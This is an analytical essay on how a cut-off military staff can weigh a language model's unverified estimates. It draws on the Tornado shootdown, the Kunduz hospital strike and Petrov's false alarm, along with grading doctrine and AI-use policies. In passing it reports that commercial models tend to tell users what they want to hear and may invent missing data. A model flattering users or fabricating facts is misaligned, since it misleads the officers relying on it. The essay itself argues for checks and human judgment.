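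In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a U.S. Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of the aircraft's crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the battery's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and they fired when no answer came.

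The Tornado's lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply was weaker confirmation that it was a missile than it seemed, because the Patriot's software already used a missing reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The same fault helped to produce the wrong classification and then seemed to confirm it. A staff makes a similar mistake when it asks a model about a regiment ten times and treats the answers as separate confirmation, although all ten are based on one old sighting.

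The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could contact its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. As a result, its crew knew little about what else was in the sky. RAF investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had known more about the wider operation. They also thought the missing communications links might have made it harder for the battery to get the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.

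The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, only one or two of which directly involve lost communications. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The rules for firing in self-defence did not do enough to protect friendly aircraft. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The planned flight routes did not take enough account of the Patriots, and the instructions for aircraft without IFF were misleading. The U.S. investigation put more emphasis on the Tornado's faulty IFF. It found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

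Better links might also have helped less than the RAF's inquiry supposed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that U.S. air defence lacked both the links and the ability to match what different radars detected. It also described a Patriot battery as "very much alone" on the battlefield. With full communications, this crew could have asked more people, but those people might not have known which radar track was the Tornado.

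Even without a communications link, the crew could have taken into account that friendly flights far outnumbered Iraqi ballistic missiles. In 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false missiles, slightly more than the nine real ones. These figures don't give the exact chance that the crew's target was friendly, because anti-radiation missiles were a separate threat, but they show why even a very accurate system can raise mostly false alarms when real targets are rare.

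Waiting would also have been a check. According to the RAF's inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, it could have killed the Patriot crew while they waited. A rule of distrusting every warning would have been dangerous too, because the Patriots had a good record against ballistic missiles, with eight successful engagements and a ninth that probably succeeded.

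### The hospital in Kunduz

The crew of the American AC-130 gunship that attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 had much more time. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) found that the crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before opening fire. Over the next half hour they fired 211 rounds, killing 30 people and wounding 37. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, later put the death toll at 42.

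The aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early to answer an urgent call, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list, which gives the locations of hospitals and other protected sites. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, this was not unusual, because crews could receive more information during the flight. But the aircraft's satellite data system failed, and the crew lost video, email and text chat with headquarters, though they could still talk by radio.

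The intended target was a government compound about 400 metres from the hospital, which Afghan forces believed insurgents had occupied. The controller, a U.S. soldier who directed air strikes from the ground, gave the crew the correct coordinates. But the crew had just moved about eight miles away to avoid what they believed was a missile attack, and their sensors were less accurate at that distance. The coordinates led them to an open field, so they looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital.

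The crew tried more than once to check their target. They asked the controller whether the compound they had found was the right one. He consulted his commander, who consulted the Afghans, and 15 seconds later he told the crew that it was. But neither the controller nor his commander could see either compound, and the controller's video receiver was not working. The crew didn't know this, so they assumed he could see the target when he answered.

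When the aircraft returned to a closer position, a crew member entered the coordinates again, and this time the sensors pointed to the correct compound. The crew now had two candidates and asked for a description of the target. The controller said it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital roughly matched, so the crew went back to it.

The description influenced the crew much as a convincing explanation would. According to the Department of Defense's briefing, it could have fitted many places in Kunduz, so the match should have changed the crew's belief very little. The coordinates were much more specific. The crew had some reason to doubt them, because they had earlier led to an empty field, but the crew could have read out the position of each compound and asked which was correct. They did not send anyone the hospital's coordinates until just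 before they fired.

The crew later asked the controller to confirm that the target was a T-shaped building, and he did. The question contained the answer the crew expected. An open question, such as "What shape is the main building?", would have been a better test because the controller would have had to supply the answer himself. Similarly, asking a local model how far away the regiment is would be a better test than asking it to confirm that the regiment is 60 km away.

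One minute before firing, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram Airfield that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. General John Campbell, who commanded U.S. forces in Afghanistan, said in his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) that the headquarters staff knew the hospital's location and had access to the no-strike list, but did not notice that the coordinates matched. They also believed that the soldiers on the ground needed immediate protection. MSF's first warnings reached U.S. officials about 11 minutes after the attack began, and commanders did not realise what was happening until 2:37 a.m., roughly 18 minutes later.

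Campbell blamed the attack mainly on avoidable human error. He listed the loss of electronic communications as a contributing failure rather than a cause. Campbell was judging his own command, but the investigators came from outside it, and the sequence of events largely supports him. The crew's voice radio worked throughout, and the one headquarters they told about the attack had the information needed to stop them. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There’s More To The Story* (2016) also argues that the equipment failures only partly explain the attack, because the crew became disoriented, broke the rules for using force and did not heed a warning.

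The ground force was short of supplies and exhausted after days of heavy fighting. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that soldiers gave up their own radio batteries to keep the controller's radio working. They had tried to print maps before entering the city, but the printer produced only large magenta blobs. The commander on the ground relied mainly on his Afghan partners' information and had no authority to order this attack. Any of these problems might have mattered even with a working data link.

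It is hard to say how much the failed satellite system raised the risk. Other aircraft had supported the same soldiers over the previous days without a similar disaster. To measure the failure's effect, investigators would need records of other flights on which the system failed, including those on which nothing else went wrong.

U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the hospital's entry on the no-strike list was correct. However, the crew had no ready access to the list. If it had been on board, ordinary software could have compared the coordinates immediately. In response to the strike, crews now load the list before take-off so that they depend less on communications during the flight, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016).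 This case strongly supports carrying reference data, though a list loaded before take-off will not include a hospital that opens the next day.

### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Soviet missile-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov judged the report to be a false alarm. The U.S. National Park Service, which preserves a former American missile site, credits his judgement with preventing a mistaken nuclear counterattack.

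Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. Physics Today reports that the main one was the small number of missiles, because he expected a real American attack to be a barrage. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual.

These reasons are not equally strong. The radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of a detection was not evidence against an attack until missiles should have come into view. The number of missiles was useful evidence immediately, because five was strangely few for the start of a nuclear war. Petrov could judge that from his own idea of how the enemy would probably fight, without an outside source.

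Petrov was also unsure of his decision. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he put his chances of being right at about even. If those odds were accurate, someone who rejected warnings at the same odds would be wrong half the time, so the outcome is poor evidence that his method was reliable. He was recalling the decision more than 30 years later, long after learning that he was right.

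Petrov had not lost his communications either, but no one could yet give him independent evidence about the launch. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says he broke his instructions by not reporting the missiles to his superiors, while the Los Angeles Times says he told his commander the system was giving false information. Both can be true if he reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

### What a better link could have changed

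| | Tornado, 2003 | Kunduz, 2015 | Petrov, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Radio relay through another battery | Voice radio, but no data or video | Working |
| Faulty equipment | The Tornado's IFF | Satellite data system; controller's video receiver | Satellite warning system |
| Training and procedure | Broad missile criteria; trust in the system | No-strike list not on board; vague descriptions; headquarters missed the match | He departed from his instructions |
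| Useful evidence without another link | How rare real missiles were | The target's coordinates | The small number of missiles |

A better link would probably have helped the Patriot crew most, because it was people outside the battery who knew that friendly aircraft were returning. At Kunduz, a data link might have let the crew receive the no-strike list and let headquarters watch the video. But the crew could also have asked about the compound by voice radio at any point during the 68 minutes. Petrov's communications worked, and a faster connection would not have helped the radar detect a missile any sooner.

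The Kunduz crew's last message to headquarters also shows why wording matters when a unit can send only a few words. The crew announced an attack and gave its coordinates, but someone at Bagram still had to think of comparing those coordinates with the list. If the crew had asked whether a protected site was at those coordinates, the officer who received the message would have known what to look up.

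## Acting on an estimate that cannot yet be checked

At 23:00 the battalion commander at the river has an estimate that nobody can confirm. Waiting for confirmation is also risky, because the regiment may arrive in the meantime. Armies acted on unconfirmed reports long before language models existed, so their doctrine already covers how to label and grade such information and who may act on it.

### Fact or assumption

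In U.S. joint doctrine, a fact is information known to be true, such as a verified enemy location. An assumption is something planners treat as true because they lack the facts and need it to finish the estimate. Marshall (2011), a retired brigadier general and former deputy director of plans at U.S. European Command, quotes both definitions in *The Joker Is Wild* and complains that doctrine requires staffs to make valid assumptions but includes no method for testing them.

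By these definitions, "the regiment is 60 km away" is an assumption based on the fact that someone reported it there 36 hours ago. A small change of wording can hide the difference. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* advises planners to write facts in the present tense, which suits its example of a standing agreement between two countries. For last week's engineer report, the same advice would turn "engineers found the bridge intact" into "the bridge is intact", which is an assumption.

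An unlabelled assumption also gains authority as it moves down the chain of command. Under the joint doctrine that Marshall quotes, subordinate commanders treat their headquarters' assumptions as true unless they have proof to the contrary, although they should challenge unrealistic ones. A company commander who reads in the battalion's order that the enemy regiment will arrive at dawn has no reason to suspect that this is a language model's estimate. Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions* teaches staffs to put assumptions in plans but not in orders, because an assumption still unconfirmed during execution has become a risk. The battalion could therefore state the old sighting as a fact in its order, list the uncertainty about the regiment's present position as a risk, and tell the companies what to do if the enemy appears somewhere else.

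Marshall suggests rating each assumption by how likely it is, how much depends on it, how soon the commander needs to know, and how sensitive the result is to a small change. The staff can measure sensitivity offline, without new information about the enemy. At 15 km/h, the regiment can cover 60 to 75 km by 05:00, allowing for the time to form its column. The model's "yes" therefore holds at 60 km but could fail at 61, so a small change in distance could reverse the estimate.

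### How to grade a model's statement

NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the content.

| Letter | Source | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

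The letter sums up the source's record, and the number applies only to the report in hand. A doubtful source may provide information that others have confirmed, which Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* lists as C1. The same article uses F6 for information of unknown validity from a source with no record.

F6 is also the right starting grade for a model's unsupported statement about the enemy. If the model is repeating a report, the staff should find the report and grade that instead. A sighting by the battalion's own scouts might have been graded B2 when it arrived, but that grade applied to the regiment's position at that time. The grade does not show the report's age, so the staff should write the time of observation beside it.

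Testing before deployment could justify a better letter for a model, but only for the kind of question tested. The same model might get a B for looking up march rates and a D for estimating where an enemy unit is after 36 hours. A single letter for the whole model would understate the reliability of its march rates and overstate that of its position estimates. If the unit later fine-tunes the model, the modified model is a new source with no record, and its letter goes back to F.

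The model's explanation should not improve a claim's credibility rating. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* (pangearesearch) defines a 2 as information that is consistent with other reporting but not independently confirmed. An explanation will usually be consistent with the reports the staff would compare it with, because the model wrote it from those same reports. Giving the claim a 2 on that basis would count the old sighting twice. In the earlier worked example, even a convincing explanation justified only a small rise in belief, hardly enough to move a claim up a six-point scale.

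An explanation can justify a lower grade if it contradicts itself or a known fact on the point at issue. A merely clumsy explanation should not change the grade, since right answers often come with poor reasons. An explanation can also lead indirectly to a better grade if it names a report that an officer then opens and grades.

The weakness of this approach is that a page of F6 ratings gives the commander very little information, and a tired reader may take F6 to mean "false" when it means "unknown". There is also no settled method for tracing a model's statements to their origins. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists this as a research question from the intelligence staff of the U.S. Air Force's 55th Wing, who want to know how to verify that a model's summaries meet the standards for American intelligence analysts.

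### Permission to act without contact

A commander who has lost contact with headquarters may still act. Under mission command, the U.S. Army leaves decisions to subordinates, within limits set by the commander's intent. This intent is a short statement of what the operation must achieve. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said in the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that orders must be simple enough to carry out without continuous communication. He added that many soldiers find mission command confusing or insincere because practice often differs from doctrine.

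Mission command gives the battalion authority and a purpose, but no information about the regiment. The purpose still helps, because it determines which mistakes would be serious. If division intends to use the bridge at noon, blowing it up on a false alarm would wreck the operation. But if division wants the enemy delayed above all else, failing to blow it up in time would be worse than blowing it up unnecessarily. The same estimate with the same grade can therefore justify opposite actions, depending on what division intends.

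The authority to act still has limits when a radio fails. The ground commander at Kunduz had no authority to order the attack on the hospital, and losing a data link did not give anyone that authority.

Adam Ropelewski, in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), argues that AI can strengthen mission command by giving leaders a better shared picture, but that relying too much on its recommendations could weaken their initiative. He quotes an Army concept that expects the benefits to come from AI with the widest access to networked sensors. A cut-off battalion has lost most of that access, so it gets less of the benefit, but relying too much on the AI could still weaken its leaders' initiative.

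### Four ways to respond

Marshall writes that a commander facing uncertainty can decline to decide, delay, or decide based on assumptions. He considers declining an abdication of responsibility when the situation could determine whether the mission succeeds. A staff with a model's estimate has a slightly different choice, because it also decides how much weight to give the estimate.

| Response | When it fits | At the river | Main danger |
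|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the estimate | No decision depends on it, or the commander would probably take it for a fact | Leave out the claim that the enemy intends to cross | It may be right |
| Use it only to raise questions | Almost always, if there is time | Ask what would make the regiment late, or send it upstream | The model's framing narrows the questions |
| Act in a way the unit can reverse | Waiting is costly and a mistake is cheap to undo | Send one company; lay charges on the bridge without firing them | Scattered forces; movement the enemy can see |
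| Act fully | Waiting would cost more than being wrong | Move the whole battalion; blow up the bridge | No way back |

Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander with a doctorate in cognitive science, works on a version of the second response at the defence AI company IntelliGenesis. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, he says that large commercial models tend to give users the answers they want to hear. His company is developing a framework for using a model to challenge the user's assumptions. If an officer reasons that A leads to B, the model prompts the officer to consider what follows if A is false. The company has a commercial interest in this approach, and the article reports no test results. But a bad question does less harm than a bad answer, because the officer loses only the time it takes to dismiss it.

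The choice between waiting and acting depends on how likely the regiment is to come and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it can reach the crossing by dawn and a 50% chance that it wants to cross there. The model's single "yes" covers both claims, so if they are independent, the chance that the regiment comes is 30%. The losses below are invented.

| Action | Loss if the regiment comes | Loss if it does not | Expected loss at 30% |
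|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Send one company | 40 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Move the whole battalion | 10 | 40 | 31 |

Sending one company is the best choice whenever the chance is between about 8% and 54%. Reversible action is attractive mainly because the staff can choose well without an accurate estimate of the chance, which it cannot get. An officer who heard only a confident "yes" and put the chance at 90% would move the whole battalion and double the expected loss.

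With these numbers, moving everyone becomes the best choice above 54%. If the full response is to blow up a bridge that division needs, so that a false alarm loses 90 points instead of 40, the threshold rises to 74%. The battalion therefore needs much better evidence before taking an action it can't undo.

Few military actions are fully reversible, though. A company on the move burns fuel, loses sleep and may reveal its position. If sending the company on a false alarm lost the battalion 20 points instead of 5, sending it would be best only for estimates between 25% and 40%. Some decisions have no intermediate option. The Patriot crew had about a minute to choose between firing and not firing, so most of the useful thinking had to be done before the war, by the people who wrote the firing rules and the software.

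The risk of waiting also depends on how long the action takes. If the battalion needs three hours to reach the crossing, the commander has to decide by 02:00, before the patrol reports at 04:00. Moving the battalion at 23:30 to a wood one hour from the crossing would postpone that decision until 04:00. The early move commits the commander to little and leaves time for the patrol's report, which is better evidence than anything on the laptop.

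### Spending one short message

If a degraded link allows only one question, the staff can use the checking rule from the theory of reliance to choose it. The value of a question is the chance that the claim is wrong, times the chance that a short reply would reveal the error, times the loss the battalion would then avoid. The numbers here are again invented, and they leave out errors the staff can catch by itself.

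| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Chance a reply reveals it | Loss avoided | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The march takes four hours at 15 km/h | 0 after a pencil check | – | – | 0 |
| The regiment marches at 15 km/h | 30% | 40% | 40 | 4.8 |
| The bridge is intact | 20% | 60% | 60 | 7.2 |
| The enemy intends to cross here | 50% | 20% | 80 | 8 |
| The regiment is 60 km away | 50% | 60% | 80 | 24 |

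Asking division about the regiment's position is worth three times as much as asking about the next claim. The regiment's intention is just as uncertain and matters just as much, but a one-line reply from division is unlikely to settle it. Division may have lost track of the regiment too, and asking about the position is the best use of the message only if there is more than a 20% chance that division has a newer sighting.

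A list of the model's claims can also leave out the most useful question. If the commander is thinking of destroying the bridge, that question is whether division still needs it. None of the five claims addresses this, so an officer who only works through the model's reasons may never think to ask.

The question should be easy to answer and hard to misread, unlike the Kunduz crew's last message. The battalion could send "Last sighting of motorized regiment by anyone: grid, time seen, source grade? Bridge status and time seen? Need reply by 0200." That is about 125 characters, so even a very slow link can carry both questions. The number of questions is more likely to be limited by the officer at the other end, who has to look up each answer. The message leaves out the model's figure of 60 km so that the reply can't simply repeat it. The battalion needs the time and source grade because without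 them it might get its own 36-hour-old report back and mistake it for news.

Staffs can do part of this work before the link fails. Commanders already keep a list of the information they need for their main decisions, and Marshall argues that the list should include whatever would confirm or refute an assumption. If division has the battalion's list, it can broadcast new sightings of the regiment every hour without waiting for a request, and the battalion could receive them even under radio silence.

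### Logging now and checking later

The commander will act on some claims before they are checked, but the staff can record them so that they are quick to check later. Marine Corps University teaches staffs to keep a record of assumptions, track each one until they confirm or reject it, and send them to higher headquarters for validation where possible. Marshall's version links each assumption to the decision that depends on it. For a model's claims, the staff would also need to record where each claim came from and who has received it.

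| Claim and age of the information | Basis | Decision that depends on it | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regiment 60 km away; seen 36 hours ago | Scouts' report, repeated by the model | One company sent to the crossing | Companies; neighbouring battalion |
| Bridge intact; seen six days ago | Engineer report | Charges laid but not fired | Companies |
| Night march at 15 km/h; no date | Model's choice, within the manual's range | Time of the final decision | Battalion staff |
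| Enemy intends to cross here; no date | Model only, graded F6 | Main defence placed at the crossing | Companies; neighbouring battalion |

Suppose the link returns at 03:00 and division reports that the regiment was 120 km away two hours ago, driving away from the river. The log shows at once that the company can come back and that the final decision no longer matters tonight. It also shows that the neighbouring battalion is still preparing for an attack at dawn. The unit should first recheck the claims behind decisions it can still change, then claims that other people are using, and the rest when there is time.

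The correction has to go to everyone who received the original claim, and they have to pass it on to anyone they told. Otherwise, someone can mistake the repeated error for confirmation. If the neighbouring battalion told division that it expected an attack at dawn, an analyst there may count this as a second source when the first battalion's own report arrives. Marking the claim "model only" from the beginning makes this less likely. But checking a claim later can't undo harm from a decision already carried out, and it would not have helped the patients at Kunduz.

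A complete log also shows how often the model is wrong under real conditions. If 14 of 40 position claims turn out to be wrong, the true error rate probably lies between 22% and 50%, and even 22% is too high to trust such claims unchecked. The count is fair only if the log includes the claims that staff rejected or ignored, so software should record every answer automatically. Officers would then have to enter only the decisions and recipients by hand. Nias, Aryal and colleagues propose something similar outside the military with Project Comprehension, a framework for analysing a model's outputs as artifacts after the event.

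### The argument over local models

Most people who argue for local models sell them or invest in them, and many are former officers. Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran who invests in defence startups, told Defense One that a model 85% as capable that works on a poor network "beats GPT-5 in a data center you can't reach." He is right, but it is harder for a local model to beat the battalion's own staff working from maps and manuals without a model. A local model is probably better for finding one page among thousands, but using it to estimate the regiment's position could be worse than using no model if officers believe the estimate.

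Better arguments for local deployment concern control. A data centre is a target, and Defense One mentions that Iran targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain. A supplier could also withdraw its service, but it could not withdraw a model file already on the battalion's laptop. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, worried that Anthropic might shut off access to its models during an operation.

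OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, describes a contract that lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval. These restrictions don't rule out an estimate that an officer reads and a commander decides on. But the agreement covers only cloud deployment, partly because fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. This limit applies whatever the purpose, so a disconnected staff can't use these models even for a fuel estimate.

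The company also says it is staying in the cloud partly so that it can run and update its own safety software and check that the military respects the limits. A local model has no such outside check. The statement does not mention the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, including gpt-oss-20b, which EdgeRunner AI adapted for military laptops.

Anthropic's own statement also concerns weapons more than staff work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks for two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and says that today's best models are not reliable enough for the second. He lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's current uses of Anthropic's model Claude, and does not object to either.

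The warning that models may invent missing data comes from Defense One, not from that statement. Defense One describes it as one of Anthropic's arguments against battlefield use but quotes no one. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) attributes two related worries to an unnamed company official, that Anthropic had not validated its model for compiling target lists and that people without the training to judge its output might use it. Compiling a target list is much closer to a staff estimate than firing a weapon is. The warning about missing data is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that Anthropic opposes using models for staff estimates.

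### What the rules require when the reviewer is out of reach

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares it with British and NATO policy. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Its original 2012 version also barred certain unmanned weapons from choosing new targets by themselves when they lose communications. But the directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to a battalion's estimate of a regiment's position. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes Michael as saying that the Pentagon is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk, but those also concern autonomy in warfare.

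British policy is much more relevant to the battalion's problem. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) explicitly covers tools that develop courses of action or plan logistics, and it warns that believable errors from language models may lead people to make poor decisions. Any document made with AI must disclose that AI was used. Where AI gives advice, the organisation should identify other sources of the same information and their origins. When AI supports an important or risky decision, a relevant expert should make additional checks.

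The policy has no specific rule for a unit that can't reach its expert, and it leaves open whether the commander should wait, act on the estimate or ignore it. The battalion's engineer officer could review a claim about the bridge, but the people best able to review a claim about the enemy's intentions are at higher headquarters. The policy does require training on unusual situations that force people back to older ways of working, and a lost link could easily be one of them. Before deploying, a staff could also mark each of its alternative sources as carried with the unit or remote, so that it knows which claims it could still check without a link.

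NATO's wording is more general. According to The Cove, the alliance calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which leaves each nation to decide what is appropriate during an outage. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on adapting its forces, told Defense One that people must stay able to criticise what AI shows them so that a false presentation does not fool them. To follow this sound advice, officers need something to compare the presentation with.

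The UK Ministry of Defence also asks developers to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" in conditions it wasn't designed for. A staff tool that fails safe would stop estimating enemy positions once the last sighting passed a set age. One that fails operational would keep answering and display the sighting's age beside every answer. The second is probably more useful to the battalion, since the commander can still use a 36-hour-old sighting to decide which roads to watch. It is also riskier, because a tired officer may overlook the sighting's age.
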